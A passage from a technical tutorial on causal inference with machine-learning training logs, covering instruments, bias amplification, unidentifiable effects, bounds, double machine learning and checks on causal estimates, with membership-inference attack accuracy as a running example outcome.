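Most of the variation in training time comes from idle computing power, which is unrelated to developers' attitudes and so works a little like random assignment. Indifference to privacy accounts for only a sixth of the variation overall, but for half of it among runs with the same idle power. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) explains that a study is more like a randomised experiment if it doesn't adjust for a variable like idle power. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*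 warns that restricting the sample can have the same effect as adjusting, as when a researcher keeps only the runs that started on a quiet day.

An instrument is easy to mistake for a confounder. It comes before the treatment, correlates with it, and correlates with the outcome among units that received the same treatment. In the example, a long run that started with little idle power probably had an indifferent developer, so idle power (I) predicts attack accuracy among runs with the same training time. To tell the difference, the researcher needs to know how developers choose training times.

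Many variables are partly instruments and partly confounders. Suppose idle power also affects attack accuracy directly, so that Y = gU + hI. The slope is then (g + 2h)/6 without adjusting for idle power and still g/2 after adjusting. If g and h are both positive, adjusting helps only when the recorded confounder affects attack accuracy more than the missing one does (h > g). If g and h have opposite signs, the two biases can cancel. For example, when h = −g/2, the unadjusted slope is correct and adjusting creates an error of g/2.

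Sources disagree about how much this bias amplification matters in practice. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) warns of a grave risk when researchers control for variables that predict the treatment strongly and the outcome weakly. *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (2023) points out that theoretical work found potentially severe amplification even from genuine confounders, but the only large simulation study found little except with instruments. The size of the correlation with the treatment may explain some of this disagreement. Controlling for an instrument multiplies the bias by only 1.3 if its correlation with the treatment is 0.5, but by 5.3 if the correlation is 0.9. Training logs may often have correlations that high, because developers set some variables by a rule based on others, such as using more data for larger models.

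Amplification is also less certain outside linear models. The 2017 paper on instruments proves that it occurs in a wide class of models where effects keep the same direction, but gives exceptions. Pearl shows that in a nonlinear model, adjusting for an instrument can reduce bias or create bias where there was none.

Amplification can help detect a missing confounder. If a researcher has good reason to believe that I is an instrument, and the estimated effect changes when they adjust for it, unrecorded confounding is a likely explanation. In the example, the change from g/6 to g/2 would be a warning. Pearl adds that this check doesn't detect selection bias, because adjusting for an instrument usually leaves that bias unchanged.

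### Two unclear passages in the leakage study

Baluta and colleagues also use a score for how well a model's outputs separate members from non-members. In one worked example, the estimated effect is either 0.12 or 0.68, depending on how the score is connected to other variables in the causal graph. The 0.68 is hard to take literally as a change in attack accuracy, because going from guessing (0.5) to a perfect attack (1.0) is a change of only 0.5. But the example does show that reversing an arrow can change the estimate substantially.

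When the gap is the treatment, a score that affects both the gap and attack accuracy is a confounder, and the researcher should adjust for it. If the gap instead affects the score, which then affects attack accuracy, the score is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the total effect. Baluta and colleagues say in this passage that size and the gap both influence the score. On that reading the score is a mediator, so an estimate that adjusts for it is not the total effect of size or of the gap.

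The arrow from the gap to the score is debatable. Both are calculated from the outputs of the same finished model, so neither comes first. The trained weights may determine both, without either affecting the other. In that case, gap ← weights → score → attack accuracy is a back-door path, and adjusting for the score would close it. The gap and the score would be correlated in all three cases, so their correlation can't show which case holds.

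In a later passage the score is the treatment, and the text and a figure caption contradict each other about whether to adjust for the gap. The gap is the only influence on the score named in the text. If it is the score's only parent, adjusting for it is enough to block every back-door path. Each of these paths begins score ← gap, and the gap can't be a collider on any of them because that arrow points out of it.

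If size also has an arrow to the score, as the earlier passage implies, adjusting for the gap alone leaves the path score ← size → attack accuracy open. It also opens another path, score ← size → gap ← training-set size → attack accuracy. Adjusting for both size and the gap closes both paths. The gap is therefore worth adjusting for under either graph, and the advice to leave it out looks like a mistake.

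### Choosing what to adjust for

Cinelli and colleagues give three conditions for a good set of adjustment variables when the researcher wants the total effect:

1. The set blocks every non-causal path between the treatment and the outcome.
2. It leaves every causal path from the treatment to the outcome untouched.
3. It doesn't open any new non-causal path, for example by including a collider.

If several sets meet these conditions, they recommend variables closer to the outcome over those closer to the treatment. Adjusting for a cause of the outcome removes noise, while adjusting for a cause of the treatment removes variation that the researcher needs. Choosing variables closer to the outcome also reduces the risk of amplifying bias from a confounder missing from the graph.

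Noda and Isozaki's stricter method first discards any valid set that would still be valid with one of its variables removed, then compares the rest. This would exclude a variable that affects only the outcome, even though including it could make the estimate more precise. Their advice makes most sense for a table of categories, where each extra variable divides the runs into smaller groups. In a linear regression, an extra variable adds only one coefficient to estimate.

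For the total effect of the gap on attack accuracy, a researcher might classify the columns of a log like this:

| Recorded variable | Assumed role | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Affects the gap and attacks | Yes |
| Training-set size | Affects the gap and attacks | Yes |
| Training time | Affects the gap, and attacks in other ways | Yes |
| Idle computing power | Affects only training time | No |
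| Number of queries the attacker can make | Affects only attack accuracy | Optional, for precision |
| Separation score | Result of the gap that affects attacks | No |
| Whether the company published the model | Result of model size and attack accuracy | No, and include unpublished models if possible |

The researcher has to judge the set of control variables as a whole, because whether to adjust for one variable can depend on which others are in the set. For example, if training time were missing from the log, the researcher would do well to adjust for idle computing power. Training times differ less among runs with the same idle power, so in a linear model they would bias the estimate less. Free software such as dagitty can find valid sets, but only for the graph the researcher gives it.

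A researcher who can't draw the whole graph can use the modified disjunctive cause criterion, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* discusses. The criterion recommends adjusting for every variable that precedes the treatment and causes the treatment, the outcome or both, except known instruments, and for proxies for unmeasured common causes. It would exclude the number of engineers in the M-bias example, because that number affects neither model size nor leakage. The exception for instruments is hard to apply, because the researcher has to know that a variable affects the outcome only through the treatment.

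## When the data and graph cannot give an answer

Some effects cannot be estimated from the logged runs, even with more runs of the same kind. Sometimes no set of variables in the log is valid for adjustment, and no other formula gives the effect. Several different effects may be consistent with the same graph and records, or more than one graph may fit the records. Even when the graph yields a formula, the formula may require comparisons between runs that nobody trained.

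### One graph, two effects

The simplest graph with an unidentifiable effect has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause U of both. To prove that no formula can compute the effect from the records, we only need two sets of equations that fit this graph and produce identical records but different effects.

Let X be 1 if a developer trained a model for a long time, and Y be 1 if an attack on the model succeeded. Let U be the developer's indifference to privacy, which nobody recorded. Suppose X and Y are equal in every run.

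| | Long training causes the leak | Indifference causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X is a coin flip, Y = X | U is a coin flip, X = U, Y = U |
| Records | Half the runs have X = Y = 1, half have X = Y = 0 | The same |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of long training | 1 | 0 |

Both columns fit the graph, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. Any formula that uses only observed probabilities gives the same number for both columns, so it must be wrong for at least one.

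The definition of identification requires every combination of values to be possible, and here X = 1 never occurs with Y = 0. If Y flips at random in 10% of runs in both columns, every combination becomes possible, the records are still identical, and the effects are 0.8 and 0.

Shpitser and Pearl prove the same result with two models in which Y is always 0 in the records. In the first model, Y stays 0 even if someone sets X. In the second, Y is 1 when X and U differ. They never differ in the records because X copies U, but if someone sets X, it differs from U half the time, so Y is 1 half the time. An intervention can therefore change the outcome even when the records show no connection.

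### Hedges

In larger graphs, the obstruction is a structure that Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, with these properties:

- Hidden common causes connect all the variables in each group, directly or in a chain.
- The larger group contains a treatment variable, and the smaller group does not.
- Within each group, arrows lead from every variable to the same final variables.
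- Those final variables are outcomes, or affect an outcome by a route that avoids the treatment.

In the two-variable graph, the larger group is X and Y, and the smaller group is Y alone.

The proof that a hedge prevents identification extends the trick with X and U. In one model, each variable is 1 if an odd number of its causes are 1. Every hidden cause reaches the final variables by two routes, so its influence cancels out. In the other model, the variables in the smaller group don't depend on the rest of the larger group. The two models produce the same records. But in the first model, setting the treatment cuts one of the two routes from some hidden cause, so its influence no longer cancels out. In the second model, setting the treatment doesn't affect the final variables.

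The front-door graph has no hedge. Training time and the attack share a hidden cause, but the only directed path between them runs through the accuracy gap, which shares no hidden cause with either. If it did, there would be a hedge, and the front-door formula would fail.

The original hedge criterion wrongly classified an effect as unidentifiable if there was a hedge for any subset of the treatments and outcomes. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting one variable is unidentifiable, but the effect of setting it together with a second variable is identified. The corrected criterion requires a hedge for the exact treatments and outcomes in question. A researcher who can't estimate the effect of one training setting may therefore still be able to estimate the effect of fixing it together with another.

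When the ID algorithm fails, it returns the part of the graph that contains the hedge, which helps in deciding what else to record. The R package by Tikka and Karvanen shows this part to the user. In the two-variable graph, a researcher could record the common causes and adjust for them, or record the mediators and use the front-door formula. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) work out, for any graph, which such additions would help. In tests that included every graph with two to six variables, their simplest conditions found a useful addition in more than 99.9% of the cases where one existed. Sometimes a single addition isn't enough. If the treatment directly affects two causes of the outcome and shares a separate hidden cause with each, the researcher has to deal with both.

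These results assume that the new variables fully account for the link they replace and share no hidden causes with any other variable. A survey of developers' attitudes to privacy would probably not meet these assumptions.

### Several graphs, several effects

In the earlier example of hill climbing, three equivalent graphs fitted the same correlations: 0.6 between model size and the gap, 0.5 between the gap and attack accuracy, and 0.3 between size and attack accuracy. In units of standard deviations, the graphs imply these effects:

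| Graph | Effect of the gap on attack accuracy | Effect of size on attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| size → gap → attack accuracy | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| size ← gap → attack accuracy | 0.5 | 0 |
| size ← gap ← attack accuracy | 0 | 0 |

*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) proposes reporting all the possible effects. Its method, IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), first estimates the equivalence class of causal graphs, or DAGs. For each graph in the class, it then regresses the outcome on the treatment and the treatment's parents, and takes the treatment's coefficient as the effect. If the outcome is a parent of the treatment, the effect is zero.

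For the gap, IDA gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smallest absolute value, here 0, is a lower bound on the size of the effect, so the records alone don't show that the gap has an effect. If every value were positive, the effect would be positive whichever graph was right.

Background knowledge can rule out some of the graphs. Running an attack doesn't change the model, so the bottom graph is impossible. The gap's effect is 0.5 in both remaining graphs, which differ only in the direction of the arrow between size and the gap. The effect of size could still be 0.3 or 0. If we also forbid arrows into model size, it must be 0.3.

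Maathuis and colleagues wanted to know which genes affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. They had measurements of nearly every gene's activity but no experiments on single genes. They suggested ranking genes by the lower bound and testing the most promising ones in the lab. A team with a long log and a small budget could choose settings to test in the same way.

Listing every graph is slow, so the fast version of IDA lists only the possible sets of parents of the treatment. It finds the same distinct effects, but not how many graphs give each one. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example where one set of parents occurs in 6 of 10 graphs, a count the fast version loses. That count gives a 60% probability only if all ten graphs were equally plausible to begin with.

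*A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) suggests summarising the set by its minimum and maximum, and describes free software for computing it. This range covers uncertainty about the direction of arrows. Each value in it also has sampling error, so the range is not a confidence interval. The original method assumes faithfulness, normally distributed data and no hidden common causes. If the fitted graph misses a real arrow, the true effect may lie outside the range.

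*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) studies equivalence classes of graphs that allow for hidden common causes. It represents each class by a partial ancestral graph, which marks the arrow ends that differ between graphs in the class. Its algorithm looks for a single formula that is correct for every graph in the class, so a researcher can sometimes estimate an effect without knowing which of those graphs is the true one.

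The records on size, the gap and attack accuracy show how this can work. Suppose we know that the gap doesn't affect size, but suspect a hidden common cause of the gap and attack accuracy. The gap would be a collider on the path size → gap ← hidden cause → attack accuracy, so size and attack accuracy would be correlated among models with the same gap. In these records they are not, so if faithfulness holds, there is no such hidden cause, and the effect of the gap on attack accuracy is 0.5. This argument depends on the correlation being zero, and with 100 configurations, a researcher can't reliably tell a correlation of 0.1 from zero.

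### Comparisons that the records lack

Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that every treatment value being compared can occur at every level of the variables adjusted for. Training records often lack overlap because developers set one variable by a rule based on another.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how the amount of training text affects a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. The amount of text is D tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has N parameters. The laboratory assumes that

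loss = a + b log N + c log D

Model size is the only confounder, and the log records it, so the graph presents no difficulty. But the laboratory has always used 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

loss = (a + c log 20) + (b + c) log N

The records therefore determine only the sum b + c. If the sum is −0.10, all of the improvement could come from larger models, all of it from more text, or half from each. The laboratory can predict the effect of scaling both together, but not the effect of adding text to a model of fixed size.

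A rule that developers follow only approximately is almost as bad. If log N and log D have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the estimate of c is about 50 times what it would be with no correlation, so the laboratory would need about 50 times as many runs for the same precision. The estimate also depends most on the few runs that depart from the rule, and developers usually have a reason for departing from it. For example, a developer may have stopped a run early because it was going badly.

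### Tests of generalization measures

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to explain why some neural networks have smaller accuracy gaps than others. Many had proposed generalization measures, which are computed from a trained network without test data and are supposed to rise and fall with the gap. One is sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights damage performance on the training data. As with the gap, researchers cannot directly set a network's sharpness to a chosen value.

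Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimisation algorithm. Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 to about the same loss. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000.

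A correlation between a measure and the generalization gap doesn't show that one causes the other, because a hyperparameter might affect both. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary measure that depends only on network depth and is random among networks of equal depth. Its rank correlation with the gap would be 0.36, but it fell to 0.11 when they varied one hyperparameter at a time and averaged the correlations.

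They also ran a test of conditional independence. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which network has the higher value of the measure, and V_g which has the larger gap. Let U_S be both networks' values of the hyperparameters in a set S. The conditional mutual information is

I(V_μ, V_g | U_S) = Σ p(u) Σ p(v_μ, v_g | u) log [ p(v_μ, v_g | u) / ( p(v_μ | u) p(v_g | u) ) ]

where the first sum is over the values u of U_S and the second over the signs v_μ and v_g. It is zero if, once we know the hyperparameters in S, the measure tells us nothing more about which gap is larger. They divide it by H(V_g | U_S), the remaining uncertainty about which gap is larger, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

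K(μ) = min I(V_μ, V_g | U_S) / H(V_g | U_S), over all S with |S| ≤ 2

There are 29 such sets, including the empty one. Taking the lowest value follows the same logic as the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if any one set makes them independent. A high K should therefore suggest a direct link.

A version of sharpness that takes the size of the weights into account had the highest score, 0.054. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points scored 0.050. The number of parameters scored zero. A measure based on how much each layer can stretch its input tended to be higher when the gap was smaller, the opposite of what theory predicts. It still scored 0.036 because mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships.

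In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to conditioning on at most two hyperparameters. Suppose batch size, depth and dropout each affect both sharpness and the gap, and sharpness has no effect on the gap. If any two of these hyperparameters are held fixed, the third can still change both sharpness and the gap, so K can be positive without a causal link. But conditioning on all the hyperparameters makes K zero for every measure, even one that does affect the gap.

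The collapse to zero comes from a lack of overlap. Once we fix all seven hyperparameters of both networks, each group contains only one pair, which always has the same signs, so there is nothing to compare. Jiang and colleagues knew that they couldn't condition on everything, and said they stopped at two hyperparameters to limit computation. They called their correlation method only a small step towards capturing causal relationships.

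Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten random seeds for each. They then changed one variable at a time and checked whether each of 24 measures moved in the same direction as the gap. They judged each measure by its worst case rather than its average. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change. Most measures did well when only the training-set size changed, but the effects of changing depth and width were harder to predict.

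This design does not identify causes, as Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge. A measure that fully explained the gap would pass every such test, but so could a measure that does not affect the gap. In their example, the norm (overall size) of a linear classifier's weights can give a useful bound on its error. Doubling all the weights doubles the norm but changes none of the predictions, so the norm can't be a cause of the error.

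Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) later used the independence test in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They applied it to the fractal dimension of the path that a network's weights follow late in training. Theory suggests that a higher dimension goes with a larger generalization gap. They varied only learning rate and batch size, with six values of each, and ran one test per batch size, conditioning on learning rate. Both hyperparameters were therefore fixed in every comparison, but the score didn't collapse because they had trained ten networks with different random seeds for each combination on these datasets.

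For networks that classify handwritten digits, 20 of 24 tests found no significant dependence between the dimension and the gap. For networks that predict house prices, 20 of 24 found dependence. Tan and colleagues treat the results on digits as evidence of independence, but 60 networks per test may be too few to detect a weak link. Dependence also does not prove causation, because differences between seeds, such as the initial weights, could affect both the dimension and the gap.

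They also experimented more directly on the initial weights by first training some networks on random labels. This gave the networks a bad starting point and a larger gap after normal training. In two of the network and dataset combinations, the fractal dimension fell instead of rising, so at least in these cases, something other than the dimension made the gap larger.

### Bounds

Even when an effect isn't identified, the records rule out some values. In the back-door adjustment example, half the models had a wide gap, and attack accuracy was 0.76 for them and 0.54 for the rest. Adjusting for model size gave an effect of 0.10, but that adjustment would be impossible if nobody had recorded size.

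Let X be 1 for a wide gap and Y be 1 if the attack is right about a randomly chosen example. We know what happens under a wide gap only for the half of the models that had one. For the other half, the probability that the attack would be right could be anything from 0 to 1:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.38 and 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.88

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.77

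The effect is therefore at least 0.38 − 0.77 = −0.39 and at most 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61. Without any records, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range. For a treatment and an outcome with two values each, the range from this calculation always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so without further assumptions, such records can never show whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

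Fairly modest assumptions can narrow the range considerably:

| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| Neither group's attack accuracy would fall below guessing (0.5) | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Widening the gap never makes an attack less accurate | 0 | 0.61 |
| With the same gap, models that had a wide gap would be at least as easy to attack as the others | −0.39 | 0.22 |
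| All three | 0 | 0.22 |

The assumption about guessing is reasonable for a sensible attack. The assumption that widening the gap never makes an attack less accurate is doubtful, since label smoothing narrowed the gap and made one attack more successful. The assumption about models with the same gap fits the suspicion that large models have wider gaps and also leak more for other reasons. Under that assumption, any confounding makes the raw difference overstate the effect, so the effect is at most 0.22. Sensitivity analysis is a related approach that calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

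### Instruments

Shpitser and Pearl mention instruments and linearity as further options when an effect isn't identified. In the earlier example of bias amplification, adjusting for the instrument, idle computing power I, made the bias worse. There is a better way to use it. As before, X is training time, Y is attack accuracy and U is the developer's indifference to privacy, but suppose that training time now has an effect b:

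X = 2I + U + e

Y = bX + gU

One more unit of idle power adds 2 units of training time and therefore 2b units of attack accuracy. Dividing the second by the first gives b:

b = cov(I, Y) / cov(I, X)

The raw slope of Y on X would be b + g/6. The hidden cause drops out of the ratio because it is unrelated to idle power.

This formula depends on the equations being linear. Do-calculus alone gives no formula because the graph with an instrument still contains a hedge. Without linearity, an instrument can still narrow the bounds on the effect. Suppose 90% of runs that start with plenty of idle power are long, compared with 10% of runs that start with little. The outcome of long training is then unobserved for only 10% of the first group, and the outcome of short training for only 10% of the second. The range for the effect therefore has a width of at most 0.2 instead of 1.

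Finding an instrument for the accuracy gap is much harder, because early stopping, regularisation and extra data all have side effects that an attack could use. If two proposed instruments give clearly different estimates in a linear model, at least one of them is invalid. Difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity also rely on changes in the treatment that hidden causes don't explain.

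### Linearity

Linearity alone doesn't solve the problem of a hidden common cause. In a linear model with one, the covariance in the records is

cov(X, Y) = b × var(X) + h

where h is the part due to the hidden cause. This is one equation with two unknowns, so the researcher needs an instrument or some other restriction as well.

Assuming linearity is more useful when the records lack a few comparisons. Suppose attack accuracy is 0.50 for small models with a narrow gap, 0.60 for small models with a wide gap and 0.70 for large models with a narrow gap, and no large model has a wide gap. If the effects of size and the gap add up, the missing value is 0.80. If a wide gap does more harm in large models, the true value might be 0.90, and no one could tell from the records that assuming linearity was wrong. The assumption doesn't help the laboratory that always used 20 tokens per parameter, because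 its equation was already linear in the logarithms.

### A few targeted runs

A few well-chosen runs can be more informative than a large log. If a hedge prevents the effect from being identified, an experiment can remove it, sometimes by intervening on a variable other than the treatment. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) gives algorithms for choosing which variables to intervene on so that no hedge remains.

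When several graphs fit the data equally well, the researcher can look for an experiment whose result would depend on which graph is correct. In the example with three equivalent graphs, randomly varying model size would change attack accuracy only if size → gap → attack accuracy is the correct graph, because size affects nothing in the other two.

For the laboratory with the fixed ratio, it might be enough to train two models of the same size, one on twice as much text as the other. If all of the improvement came from more text, c is −0.10, and doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.10 × log 2, or about 0.07. If it all came from larger models, the loss wouldn't change. If the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a drop of 0.07 would be easy to detect. The result would hold for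 models of that size, and the laboratory would have to rely on its equation again to extend it to larger ones.

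## Estimating the effect and testing the assumptions

A formula for a causal effect uses exact probabilities, but the researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of training runs. Adjusting for model size, for example, means comparing runs whose models are the same size, and few runs match exactly. An estimator therefore has to combine runs that are similar but not identical.

### Four estimators

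| Estimator | Takes in | Computes | Assumes, besides the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified averages | Runs sorted into bins by confounder | Difference in mean outcome within each bin, weighted by the bin's share of runs | Confounders hardly vary within a bin, and each bin has runs with both treatment values |
| Matching | Runs and a measure of how similar two runs are | Average difference between each run and the most similar run with the other treatment value | Every run has a close match |
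| Linear regression | Numerical columns | Coefficient of the treatment | Effects are linear and add up |
| Double machine learning | Any columns, and two prediction algorithms | Slope of the unpredicted part of the outcome on the unpredicted part of the treatment | The algorithms predict well, and the treatment has the same effect per unit in every run |

Baluta and colleagues describe adjustment as binning. A bin holding all their networks with 12,704 to 203,264 parameters would cover a sixteenfold range of sizes, so size could still confound comparisons within it. Narrower bins reduce this confounding but contain fewer runs, and five confounders with three levels each already make 243 bins. Matching has no fixed bins, but with many confounders even the most similar run may be quite different.

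Linear regression fits Y = θD + βX + noise, where Y is the outcome, D is the treatment and X stands for the confounders. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to get exactly the same θ. The researcher predicts Y from X and D from X, and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted values. The slope of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals is θ.

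Double machine learning follows the same steps without requiring straight lines. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

where g and m can be any functions, and U and V are noise. The procedure for training records would be:

1. Divide the configurations into groups, for example five.
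2. For each group, use the other four to train one algorithm that predicts Y from X and another that predicts D from X.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get the residuals Ỹ and D̃.
4. Compute θ̂ = Σ D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ D̃ᵢ².

If a configuration's gap is 4 points wider than predicted from its settings, and its attack accuracy is 2 points higher than predicted, it gives a slope estimate of 0.5. The formula averages these estimates, giving more weight to configurations whose gaps are further from their predicted values.

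Prediction algorithms usually smooth their predictions to avoid overfitting, which makes them systematically wrong in places. If the researcher corrected only the outcome for X, these errors would bias θ̂ directly. Correcting the treatment too makes the bias depend on the product of the two prediction errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias on the order of 1%. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, an estimator that corrected only the outcome was badly biased, while one that corrected both was approximately unbiased. Cross-fitting, which predicts each group with algorithms trained on the other groups, prevents a separate bias caused by overfitting.

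Ji and colleagues used this method for their fairness metrics, but its results can depend on the choice of algorithm. When Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed data from an online labour market, reasonable algorithms gave substantially different estimates, so it is sensible to report estimates from several. With only a few dozen configurations, flexible algorithms have little data to learn from, and a simple regression may do better.

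Double machine learning also can't correct a bad choice of variables, such as including a mediator in X. If the settings predict the gap almost perfectly, the treatment residuals are close to zero and the estimate becomes very imprecise. The laboratory that always used 20 tokens per parameter had the same lack of overlap.

### Counting independent runs

Suppose a team trains 40 configurations with 50 random seeds each. The resulting table has 2,000 rows, but the team chose the settings only 40 times. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating such rows as independent, and compares it to simulating a network once and counting a million data packets as a million experiments.

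For a treatment that is the same for all seeds of a configuration, the effective number of runs is roughly

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of seeds per configuration and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that lies between configurations. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 runs are worth about 78 independent ones, and a standard error that assumes 2,000 is about five times too small. Even with unlimited seeds, the effective number would never exceed 40/0.5 = 80. The team would learn more about the settings by training more configurations.

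The simplest remedy is to average the results across seeds and analyse one row per configuration. Krishnamachari also suggests a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related runs, or a model with separate variation at each level. In double machine learning, all seeds of a configuration should go into the same fold so that the algorithms don't train on near-copies of the runs they predict.

Seeds can be independent units when the question concerns a single training procedure. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned with five seeds. It keeps one fine-tuning seed per copy, which gives 25 independent runs instead of 125 related ones.

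### Why good predictions do not validate a graph

Baluta and colleagues support their causal models by reporting a predictive power of 0.90 on unseen experiments. In *DoWhy*, a paper on their free software for causal analysis, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) point out that held-out data are the standard test of a prediction algorithm, but that causal estimates have no equivalent test.

The three equivalent graphs of model size, the gap and attack accuracy show why. If a researcher fitted each graph to the same records and used it to predict attack accuracy in new runs from size and gap, all three would predict 0.5 times the gap, in standard deviations, and ignore size. Their errors would therefore be identical on any number of held-out runs. But enlarging a model by one standard deviation would raise attack accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations under size → gap → attack accuracy, and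 would have no effect on it under the other two graphs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data cannot answer some questions about interventions.

Choosing variables for their predictive accuracy can make a causal estimate worse. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a treatment has an effect of 10, all of it through a mediator. Adjusting for the mediator gives an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval. The mediator is closer to the outcome, so it will usually predict the outcome better than the treatment does. A researcher who wanted good predictions would therefore keep it.

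Held-out runs are still useful for detecting overfitted equations or a badly wrong functional form. Runs in which someone set the variables are better evidence about causes. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) argues for judging causal models by the effects they predict, but found that 21 of 91 papers surveyed used only observational measures. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant, 2016) shows that the number of correct arrows in a model is often a poor guide to how accurately it predicts the effects of interventions.

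### Checks on the graph and the estimate

A graph with missing arrows implies independences that a researcher can test. The four-variable leakage graph implies only one independence, between model size and training-set size. If the team chose the two sizes independently, the test will normally pass, even if the gap has no effect on attacks or shares a hidden cause with them.

Larger graphs imply many independences, and some tests will fail by chance even if the graph is right. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) judge the number of failures by shuffling the variables among the graph's nodes. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few failures as the original, they reject the original as no better than random. They also check whether the test can be informative by counting the shuffled graphs that are equivalent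 to the original. For the leakage graph, 4 of the 24 possible shuffles (17%) are equivalent, so the test is uninformative at the 5% level.

Eulig and colleagues found that many graphs from experts and algorithms do no better than random graphs when tested against data. If an algorithm fitted the graph, testing it on new runs is fairer than testing it on the same records. The algorithm left out arrows to match the independences in those records, so passing a test on them is weaker evidence for the graph.

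Other checks apply to the estimate. The first three in this table are among those in DoWhy.

| Check | Expected result | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment: replace the treatment with random numbers | Effect near zero | Programming errors, a faulty estimator | A hidden confounder |
| Random common cause: also adjust for a column of random numbers | Almost no change | An unstable estimator | A real common cause missing from the records |
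| Data subsets: repeat the analysis on random parts of the data | Little change | Dependence on a few unusual runs | A bias present throughout the records |
| Held-back interventions: predict the results of runs in which someone set the variable | Predictions match the results | A wrong graph or hidden confounding | Errors in effects or ranges that the runs did not test |

An estimate can pass the first three checks and still be entirely wrong. In the earlier example of bias amplification, training time had no effect on attack accuracy, but developers' indifference to privacy affected both, which produced a slope of g/6. The placebo check replaces training time with random numbers, which are unrelated to developers' attitudes, so the placebo effect is about zero and the estimate passes. It also passes the other two checks, because the slope stays at about g/6 when we add a random column or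 use half the runs.

The placebo check can miss hidden confounding, because replacing the treatment also removes its connection to the confounder. Sharma and colleagues therefore overstate what the check can do when they describe it as able to detect an error in any part of the analysis, including the graph. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) likewise warn in *Making sense of sensitivity* that an analysis can pass placebo tests and still be missing confounders.

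A real variable makes a more demanding placebo if the treatment can't affect it but a hidden confounder probably would. In the front-door example, a researcher could use whether the developer rounded the model's output probabilities. Training time doesn't cause rounding, so if the two are still associated after adjustment, a hidden common cause, such as concern for privacy, is likely. But the lack of an association wouldn't rule out a confounder that doesn't affect rounding.

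Held-back interventions provide the strongest test. Suppose the analysis predicts that doubling the training set will lower attack accuracy by 0.05. The team records this prediction, then trains five models on each amount of data, with all other settings the same. If attack accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.03 either way. The test could distinguish an effect of 0.05 from no effect, but not from an effect of 0.03.

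The effect of the gap is harder to test, because the team would have to compare several methods of narrowing it, as in the obesity researchers' test.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Without interventions, the data alone can't refute the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes. They can't confirm it either. But a researcher can calculate how much bias a hidden confounder of a given strength would cause. For a linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett derive

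|bias| = SE × √( df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) )

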